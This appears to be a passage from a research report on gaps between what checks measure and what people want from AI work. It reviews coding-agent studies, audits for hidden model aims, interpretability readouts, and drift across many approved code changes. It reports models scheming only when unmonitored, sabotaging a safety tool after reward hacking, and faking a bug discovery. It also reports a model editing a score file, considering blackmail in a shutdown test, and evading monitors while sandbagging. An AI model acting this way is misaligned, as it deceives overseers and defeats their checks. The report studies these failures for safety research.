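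For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent approval rate would therefore score 50.

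Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, and better tests might have caught those problems.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. But METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

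METR also did not study how the models were trained. Its results fit heavy training on automated tests, but they would look similar if good style were harder to learn. The differences from one model to the next are more suggestive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, maintainers' approval hardly rose, while many code changes went from failing the tests to passing them with poor quality. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. So a model can get better at the tests without producing much more work that maintainers would accept, but code quality can also improve later.

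Tests can also reject good work. METR had maintainers review a small set of changes that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid change on one of 27 issues. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro also found tests that reject correct work. If such a test were used as a training reward, it would teach an AI to prefer whichever correct solution the test's writer had in mind.

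### Whether the gap closes or moves

Much of this gap looks fixable. Maintainers can say what is wrong with a change, so a developer could train a reward model on their reviews and reward readable code directly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's first study, *METR Research Update*, thought that more detailed reward models had already solved the problem, citing the polished proofs Google DeepMind's system wrote for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter gave no data, and a proof is easier to grade than most work because it is either valid or not. But Kim and Lee's translator also suggests that some apparent drawbacks of checkability come from crude methods.

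Catalini and colleagues agree that AI expands what people can measure, because it turns things nobody used to record into data. But they expect the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can feasibly verify to widen, because more computing power keeps making the work cheaper, while checking it takes human time and experience. Companies would then have an incentive to use unverified work, and hidden failures would accumulate. Catalini and colleagues also argue that using AI to check AI would give false confidence, because the two are likely to share blind spots.

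Their argument depends on how much human time a check takes. If debate worked as well in practice as in the theorems, where the judge reads very little, the cost of verification could fall along with the cost of doing the work. The judging experiments only partly support this.

Adding a third feature to Neth's example shows how a gap can shrink and move at the same time. Let true utility be x + y + z, with 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30 and no feature below zero. The best state has each feature at about 3.32, for a total of 9.97. If the company can check only x, the AI drives y and z to zero and the total is 4.81. If the company learns to check y as well, the total rises to 7.72. The shortfall drops from 5.16 to 2.25, but z is still at zero. The company sees no room for improvement in its own measurements, because x + y is already at its maximum.

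In this model, the new check does no harm because z had already fallen as far as it could. Real training usually stops well before that point. The math solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment started out readable and became unreadable only as training on correctness continued. Rewarding one more quality could therefore draw effort away from those that remain unrewarded, as a bonus for speed did with Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor. It could also improve the unrewarded qualities, if readable code makes it easier for engineers to notice a design that will fail next year.

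We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger, because none of them added checks one at a time while tracking a quality that was not rewarded. A developer could run such an experiment on software by rewarding passed tests, then adding rewards for readability and later documentation, and asking maintainers after each stage how hard the code would be to change. If maintainers judged the code harder to change as the rewarded qualities improved, the gap between the metrics and what people want would be shifting to qualities that are not rewarded.

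Qualities that take longer to appear than training lasts are the most likely to stay out of the reward. A company can replace an hour of code review with an automated check that takes a second, but it can't observe today whether customers will resent a two-year contract when it ends. It could train a model on old contracts to predict customers' resentment, then reward its support AI for keeping the prediction low. This would let the company check more, but it would also give the AI a new proxy to optimize, and the proxy's errors might not show up for two years.

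## Experiments and audits on what AI systems are trying to do

A support AI that cared whether customers would resent their contracts would have no reason to exploit the errors in a model that predicts resentment. Researchers who work on AI motives try to find out whether an AI has such an aim, and to change its aims if it doesn't. Nobody knows for certain what an AI really wants, so there is no correct answer to check their findings against. But they can train an AI to have a particular aim and then see whether people who don't know about it can find it.

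### Planting an aim and searching for it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the reward models used in RLHF have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model catered to these biases and hid that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim, and three of them found it.

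People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, trying to make the user emotionally attached, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then wrote ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

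With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied snippets of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did not match the best prompting tools overall. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average across the tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

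Checking a guess about an AI's aims is much easier than coming up with the right one. The investigator often had the evidence but missed what it meant. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and a tool's summaries described this, but the investigator took it for flattery.

These rates may be too high or too low as a guide to real audits. Ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behavior planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually. But their investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and they expect more capable models to make better use of the tools.

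*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to report their own hidden objectives. It points out that a probe can only sort cases into categories, such as models with and without a misaligned objective, while an auditor also needs to know what the objective is.

### Reading internal representations

Gurnee and colleagues try to read a model's unspoken concepts as words. A language model processes text by updating long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and the last list determines the next word. For each layer, they measured how a small change in that layer's list, h, changes the final lists at that point in the text and later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts gives a matrix J. The readout is then

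softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's own table for turning a final list into scores for words. The result is a ranking of the words that the model's current state disposes it to produce, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could talk about in general from those it happens to be about to mention.

The researchers tried this on the model that catered to biased reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its readouts even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared in those of a comparison model without the hidden aim. This is an impressive result, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have seen them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

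Researchers can also use the method to suppress a concept and see how the model's behavior changes. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them its reasoning included a remark that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", these remarks appeared in only 3 percent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

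So the model's good behavior depended partly, but not mostly, on recognizing the test. It still refused in 93 percent of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The other 7 percent is a poor estimate of how often it would resort to blackmail in a real office, because deleting concepts puts a model in a state it never otherwise enters.

Gurnee and colleagues list some serious limits. The basic method finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and the readouts might miss a misaligned habit that has become automatic.

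### Varying what the AI stands to gain

Researchers can also study an AI's motives by changing its incentives and seeing whether its behavior changes. A scheming AI, in the usual sense, does what its developers intend when it thinks they are testing it and pursues its own goals when it thinks they aren't. If an AI follows a rule only when it is observed, it probably doesn't value the rule for its own sake.

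Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues built a model whose goal was to help as many people as possible (*Training Natural Schemers*, 2026). In one of three tasks, it worked as a sales agent for a company that wanted every customer steered to the paid plan, even though the free plan suited them. The researchers measured how much more often the model followed company policy when monitored than when unmonitored. Depending on the task, this gap was 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 43 to 95 points afterwards.

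The reward covered only the quality of the work and obedience to the policy. The researchers monitored every training session, so a model that always obeyed and one that obeyed only under observation would have earned the same reward. In two of the three tasks, a comparison model without the implanted traits didn't learn to obey only under observation. In the third it did to some extent, but without the reasoning about oversight, so the traits mattered as well as the training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues think ordinary training could produce such traits, which is plausible, but in this experiment they had to implant them. They also cite a study in which unmodified models rarely schemed without adversarial prompting.

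Developers now acknowledge that evaluation awareness weakens all such tests. If an AI can tell a test from real use, its behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. For example, after the anti-scheming training that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in September 2025, a model that schemes less in tests may no longer aim to scheme, or it may have become better at spotting tests. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite that study when they name evaluation awareness as a possible confounder. They checked their own model for it and found almost none.

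Other models do reason about how people grade them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that this kind of reasoning became more common across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model. It also found that models sometimes recognized a test of their preferences and then chose against what the stated grader wanted. This was rare in the o3 versions and more common in GPT-5.5. A model that does this could look indifferent to its grader because it recognized the test.

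### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Much of the evidence so far comes from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. In the experiment with the sales agent, the trained model reasoned explicitly about oversight in 92 to 100 percent of the runs where it was monitored and obeyed. An auditor could read this reasoning as long as models keep writing it down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform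 without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Astra can be better aligned and still hard to monitor, because the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability by how much the reasoning reveals about misbehavior. A model can misbehave less often and still reveal less when it does. But less revealing reasoning could also lower the number of flags, if the flagging relied partly on that reasoning. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests of whether the model stays within its authorized scope.

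The evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to try, so it doesn't show that Astra is inclined to. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting its architecture, a looped Transformer, and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that the field needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Internal readouts are the obvious candidate, but the AuditBench results suggest that they aren't yet good enough to replace the chain of thought for auditing.

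### How bad grading can create bad motives

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a failure of verification can give a model bad motives. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how they gave a model hints about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the way a task is graded. It also developed behaviors that nobody had trained into it. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

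Ordinary safety training with human feedback repaired the model's behavior in chat but not in programming. Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same series of models and found words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the models' readouts on ordinary coding requests. The safety training had weakened this signal but not removed it.

The most effective remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated, but this no longer led to sabotage and deceit. Strict warnings against cheating made the problem worse. The proposed explanation is that a model learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules only when it cheats against instructions. Anthropic uses the technique when training Claude to limit the effects of cheating that the company fails to notice.

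*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with a Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions failed. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while models that cheated with permission scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat. However, giving permission may not be a reliable remedy. The paper mentions another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit, and Anthropic has noted that effective prompts are hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

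In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that such remedies can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In inoculated models, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the training was more like Anthropic's, but it did not disappear. These were small experiments without reinforcement learning, so the rates are weak evidence about Claude.

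Better verification would remove this cause of bad motives, because a model can't learn to cheat a grader it can't fool. Jose and Stastny's models stayed much less misaligned when trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes. But it wouldn't remove every cause. The reward in the sales experiment contained no error to exploit, and training still widened the gap between the model's monitored and unmonitored behavior.

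### Training against failures that benchmarks can measure

Researchers can also directly train away undesired behavior, and AI systems have begun to do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure at a time in a small model. The ten failures included deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and saw its score before trying again.

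For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 90 percent on two benchmarks and zero on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't neglect any benchmark. They never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

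The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly still worked in longer conversations with an automated auditor. For deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. This comparison favors the agents because the 28 researchers could not test and revise the ideas they submitted, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison.

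When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Several different proxies were therefore much better than one, but they were still proxies. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks for them already exist, and they contrast them with alignment problems where success is hard to score. This choice reflects legibility bias within motive work. If agents can quickly fix the failures that have benchmarks, research on other problems may fall behind, although people could also have more time to work on them. Agents can also make progress on some of the harder problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

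Passing a benchmark also doesn't show how deeply a model has changed. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model by training it on some 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, so by these tests it held the belief. Yet when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without this preparation, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

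Gurnee and colleagues had more success with a related idea. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behavior also improved in uninterrupted work. Most of the improvement disappeared when they suppressed the concepts this training had added, so what the model would have said if interrupted did influence its behavior. The results may differ because Gurnee and colleagues tested the model as it was, while Jose and Stastny tested the effect of further training. A company that keeps training its support AI on new conversations would need both kinds of test.

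### What a model knows and doesn't say

Interpretability can in turn help with verification. An AI may know something that its overseers can't check and that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of finding out what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*. If the support AI tells a customer that a fault is gone but knows it isn't, the company can catch the false claim by finding out what the AI knows, without having to understand the fault itself.

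Some of the readouts in Gurnee and colleagues' paper come close to showing what a model is trying to do. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a large program and decided to add one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the readout as the model wrote that it would "add" something, before its text contained any sign of deception. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file containing the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. A reviewer who saw only the score would have thought the model had succeeded.

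*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested the idea more systematically by training models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. Reading the models' internal activity consistently helped the auditor, but making a model continue from a prepared opening helped more, which agrees with AuditBench.

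These secrets were simple facts that the researchers had planted, so they could check the auditor's guesses. A company has no known answers to check against in the cases where it most needs this method. A word like "fake" also gives much less information than a report, since it doesn't identify what is fake, and the model could be mistaken. Training the model to avoid such words might also teach it to hide the signal, as Shah and colleagues warned about monitors.

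The method is also limited to what the AI knows. Like debate, it would help managers who had overlooked the later cost of the lock-ins, but not managers who knew about it and gave it little weight.

### The drift that good motives leave

Neth's two-feature example can be used to calculate how much drift remains under each of the three meanings of "good motives". The calculation is original to this report. As before, true utility is x + y, where x comes this quarter and y comes later, and true utility starts at 6. Suppose that the AI can see y but nobody at the company can check it, and that the AI diverts nothing to its own ends.

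| What the AI wants | Managers who weight x and y equally | Managers who give y a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| A high score, which covers only x | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| What the managers want now | 6.64 | 5.05 |
| What they would want on reflection, if that means equal weights | 6.64 | 6.64 |

An AI that faithfully pursues the proxy as its goal will do as badly as the proxy does, whoever manages it. The model that catered to biased reward models is a real example of something close to this. It did what the reward models scored highly, such as adding needless chocolate to recipes, and researchers called it misaligned because nobody wanted that behavior.

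The middle row shows why work on AI motives could achieve something that verification can't. With patient managers, an AI that shares their goals reaches the best state even though half of what matters can't be checked. With short-sighted managers, the same AI reaches a value of only 5.05, which is also the value reached by perfect verification with an AI that faithfully follows the score. The last row requires an AI that acts on a judgment the managers haven't made. These results all assume that the AI sees y correctly.

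The sales experiment shows the same limit in a trained model. The company wanted every customer on the paid plan. A perfect audit would have revealed that the model followed this policy only when observed, and a perfect repair would have made it follow the policy all the time. The sales agent would then have been honest and loyal to the company, and more customers would have paid for a plan they didn't need. Deceiving the company is still a bad way to protect customers, because a model that hides its conduct for a good reason looks the same from outside as one that hides it for a bad reason.

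Current audits mostly test part of the second meaning, whether the AI wants what its principal now wants. In AuditBench, an auditor succeeds by naming one behavior from a list that the researchers wrote. Finding none of those behaviors wouldn't show that a model shares its developer's goals in general. The audits do go beyond the first meaning, because they count it as a fault when a model chases a flawed reward, however faithfully it does so. None of them tests the third meaning. An auditor would need to know what the principal would conclude on reflection, and nobody has an answer key for that either.

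The list also depends on who writes it. AuditBench treats flattery, excessive deference and encouraging emotional attachment as faults, although some users might enjoy these and a company might find that they raise renewals. If the software company commissioned its own audit, its managers would decide which aims count as hidden and unwanted. They would want to hear about the closed tickets but not the lock-ins, which they already know about and like.

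## Field data on drift across many approved actions

Even a loyal AI with a competent reviewer can do damage that nobody sees in any single action. Checking each action limits how much harm that action can do, but not the total harm, which grows with the number of actions.

Suppose the software company also lets its AI change the product's code, and the AI makes 10,000 changes in a year. Each change removes 0.01 percent of what is left of a quality that nobody measures, such as how easy the product is to repair. No reviewer would reject a change over so small a loss. At the end of the year, about 37 percent of it remains (0.9999^10,000).

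More careful reviews wouldn't help much. If a reviewer can estimate each change's effect with a typical random error of 1 percent, averaging all 10,000 estimates shrinks the error to 0.01 percent, which is still as large as the effect of a single change. Assessing the whole product once in January and again in December, with the same 1 percent error each time, would make the loss obvious. But the company has to keep comparing with January. If it releases a new version after every 50 changes and compares each version only with the last, each drop will be half a percent, which is smaller than the error.

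### How the losses add up

The example assumes that every error is in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the quality by 0.01 percent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the net effect over the year would typically be about 1 percent. Optimization makes one-sided errors likely, because an AI that can trade a little of an unmeasured quality for a better score will always trade in the same direction.

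Losses can also come from combinations of changes. Ten thousand changes form about 50 million pairs, so if one pair in a million conflicts, there are about 50 conflicts. A reviewer who looks at each change by itself will miss them. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes a similar process, "agentic entropy", in which AI agents with a limited view of a codebase make changes that work locally but move the codebase as a whole away from its intended design.

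Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured something like this in the laboratory in *SlopCodeBench*. They had 15 AI models build 36 programs in stages, each extending its own earlier code. One program searches source files, at first only in Python and later in other languages, so a model that writes Python-specific logic everywhere makes the later stages harder. In 77 percent of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complex. Redundant code grew in 75.5 percent. Code in 473 open-source projects deteriorated less often and by less. Asking the models for better code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline. However, the best model passed every test at only 14.8 percent of the stages, so the decline was mostly in work that a strict check would have rejected.

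Errors can add up in a different way when AI systems check the work of other AI systems. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 changes contain a serious flaw, and an AI checker misses 10 percent of flaws. One checker lets 10 through, and a second checker whose mistakes are independent would cut this to 1. But suppose both checkers always miss the same 8 flaws, perhaps because both are copies of the model that wrote the code. Each checker still misses 10 in 100 when tested alone, but together they let about 8 through. Catalini and colleagues warn of such shared blind spots but don't measure how common they are.

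Finally, some of the harm may fall on people whom no check covers. The support AI might solve thousands of tickets by telling customers to switch off a security program that interferes with the product. Each customer is satisfied and each ticket passes review, but more computers get infected and send malicious email to strangers. Combining all the review results would not reveal this harm, because none of the reviews measured it.

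### The low-stakes argument

Unlike a single large action, many small ones also leave time to learn from mistakes. Paul Christiano based an argument on this in *low stakes alignment* (2021), where he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. Developers can then train the AI on the decisions it faces. When circumstances change, the AI may do badly for a while, but developers keep retraining it and lose little in the meantime. The main remaining task is to evaluate decisions well.

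To make this precise, Christiano defines the value of a decision as the expected utility if the AI makes that decision now and behaves as an aligned AI would from then on. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change this value, k the number of decisions that pass before the AI can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

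ρk√T.

In the example, ρ is 0.01 percent and T is 10,000. If retraining is immediate, k is 1, and with a constant of 1 the loss is about 1 percent instead of 63 percent. Researchers can prove a bound of this form only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

The loss is so much smaller because the evaluation counts each decision's full share of the long-run effect. A change that reduces repairability by 0.01 percent scores 0.01 percent lower than a harmless alternative, so training discourages it. The evaluation also covers combinations of changes. It starts from the current state of the world, so the second of two conflicting changes loses points for the conflict. The scores can be noisy because random errors average out over many decisions, but the bias from a reviewer who consistently overlooks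 a small harm does not.

Correction also has to come in time. If the support AI signs 100 lock-in contracts a day and the company learns how customers feel about each one only when it expires after two years, k is about 73,000. The bound is then useless unless each contract matters extremely little. Christiano acknowledges that feedback on some decisions takes years, and settles for doing as well as an aligned AI in expectation. He also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

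The argument is therefore compatible with aggregate drift. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". He shows that a good enough evaluation of each decision would prevent this, but considers finding such an evaluation an unsolved problem. A later commenter on the post thinks existing techniques have largely solved it.

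The evaluation must also reflect somebody's utility. Managers who give later costs a tenth of their full weight would score the 0.01 percent loss as 0.001 percent, and an AI trained perfectly on their scores would accept that loss for a tiny gain this quarter.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Companies check code changes with reviews and tests rather than evaluating the full long-run effect of each one. A few studies now show what happens to these checks as AI increases the volume of work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that makes customer support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

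The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI accounted for only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

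Developers may game a public target like this, and the researchers checked for that. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The increase was larger for new features and bug fixes than for routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of it. This is good evidence against the crudest kinds of metric drift, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show what the added code was worth.

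The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, these shares imply that people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but that about nine times as many went through without any human review. The company judged its success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect these changes in review.

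He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

### What flat revert rates can rule out

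Stable revert rates are evidence against a sudden rise in serious, visible failures, because engineers would probably have undone more AI-written changes if those changes had been breaking the product far more often than before. They are much weaker evidence against slow decline, because engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and prefer undoing it to patching it. In the example of 10,000 changes, the company would merge every one and revert none, and would still lose 63 percent of the quality.

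The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays stable. After adjusting for other factors, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became a smaller share of pull requests even though there were more of them. They conclude that they cannot rule out quality problems, such as defects or hard-to-maintain code, with their measures.

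The strongest evidence against hidden harm from approved changes comes from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which covers about 2,800 public code repositories instead of a single company. It compared 33,596 pull requests by five AI coding agents with 4,027 by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5 percent for people's changes, 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. None of the five agents' code needed more follow-up work per line than human code.

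That result covers later upkeep, which is the right kind of outcome, but only for three months and for agents from before August 2025. The method misses cases where someone quietly rewrote the code. It also counts later changes only to the file that a pull request changed most, then divides by the size of the whole pull request, which understates the upkeep of very large ones. Claude Code had the lowest figure, and its typical pull request was about eight times as large as those of the other groups. People may also have given the agents easier tasks.

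Results from other studies are mixed. He et al. cite work on open-source projects, including their own earlier study of the coding tool Cursor, that found code complexity grew after developers adopted AI. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage for developers who later extended code written with AI help. The field data so far do not show aggregate drift in repairability, but they probably would not show it even if it were happening.

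### More code than finished software

Another gap lies between the amount of code people write and the amount of software that reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing platform, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and the number of released versions by 30 percent.

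Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent slightly overstates the gap between commits and releases. The commit figure includes agents that work on their own, while the release figure excludes them because they can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. With the values they fitted, the output of a stage in the standard form of such a model is

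(0.75x^−3 + 0.25h^−3)^(−1/3),

where x is the input from the previous stage and h is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. If x doubles and h stays the same, output rises by 43 percent. Even an unlimited x would raise it by only 59 percent. Over several stages, a huge increase in code therefore shrinks to a modest increase in releases.

Anyone who judged AI by the number of commits would greatly overestimate what users gained from it. Releases did rise, though, so users may not have lost anything. Some of the shrinkage between commits and releases may even be a good sign, if people are stopping bad code before release. But although many more new apps appeared in app stores from 2025 on, total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase, and a larger share of them found almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether these apps are worse or whether people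 haven't found them yet.

### Two models of limited review

Two theoretical papers from 2026 predict where such trends lead. Both are models built on assumptions, not findings about real companies.

Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of AI work to fall faster than the cost of checking it, so they predict that people will be able to afford to verify a shrinking share of it. If a team can check 100 changes a week and the AI's weekly output grows from 100 changes to 400, the share the team can check falls from all of them to a quarter. In their model, the most dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

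The capacity to verify work may also shrink in absolute terms. People learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so companies that automate entry-level jobs would train fewer future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that once the rate at which decisions need approval exceeds the rate at which a person can understand them by some factor, review stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse. The reviewer still signs, but does so because the automated tests passed. Nobody then has both the authority to approve the change and the understanding to answer for it. Adding more automated tests makes this worse, because busy reviewers rely on them instead of reading the code.

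The data from He and colleagues partly fit this account. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, which is consistent with a fixed capacity, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. But even before AI use took off, about half of all pull requests received only approvals without comment. Human review also declined over many months with no obvious breaking point, and AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author. Romanchuk and Bondar do not estimate the critical factor, so their claim of a sudden breakdown is hard to test.

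Their model leaves out the reversible or low-stakes decisions that Christiano's argument is about. Code changes are hard to classify this way. An engineer can undo any one of the 10,000 changes in a minute, but by December thousands of later changes depend on the early ones, and undoing them all would mean rebuilding the product.

### Checking the total

If the harm is visible only in the combined effect of many changes, the company could measure that effect directly. It could give engineers the same set of repairs to make on the January and December versions of its product and compare how long they take, without first finding the responsible changes. This would catch one-sided errors, conflicts between changes and flaws that every AI checker misses, provided these problems make repairs slower. It wouldn't catch harm to outsiders unless someone chose to measure that too.

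Sampling takes less work than checking every change, but it only finds problems that a close look at a single change can reveal. If 1 percent of changes contain a recognizable flaw, an auditor who examines 300 random changes has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if every change does 0.01 percent of damage, the auditor can examine all 10,000 individually and find nothing. Detecting that damage requires assessing many changes together.

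In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose sampling larger units of work at AI companies. They argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. An independent auditor would pick a whole contribution, such as a new training method, which might include hundreds of changes. The people responsible would have to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. If they couldn't, development that depends on it would pause until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes such understanding a condition for continuing development. A team could pass the audit and still overlook a slow decline, but it would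 be better placed to notice one.

A debate could be about a whole policy, such as whether the AI should keep changing code without human review. The opposing debater would gain by pointing to a decline that no single change reveals. But it couldn't prove the decline by adding up judgments of 10,000 separate changes, because an error of 0.01 percent in each judgment could account for the entire loss. The stability condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues need for their proofs excludes arguments of this kind. The debater would need to measure the product as a whole and compare the result with a record of its condition made in January.

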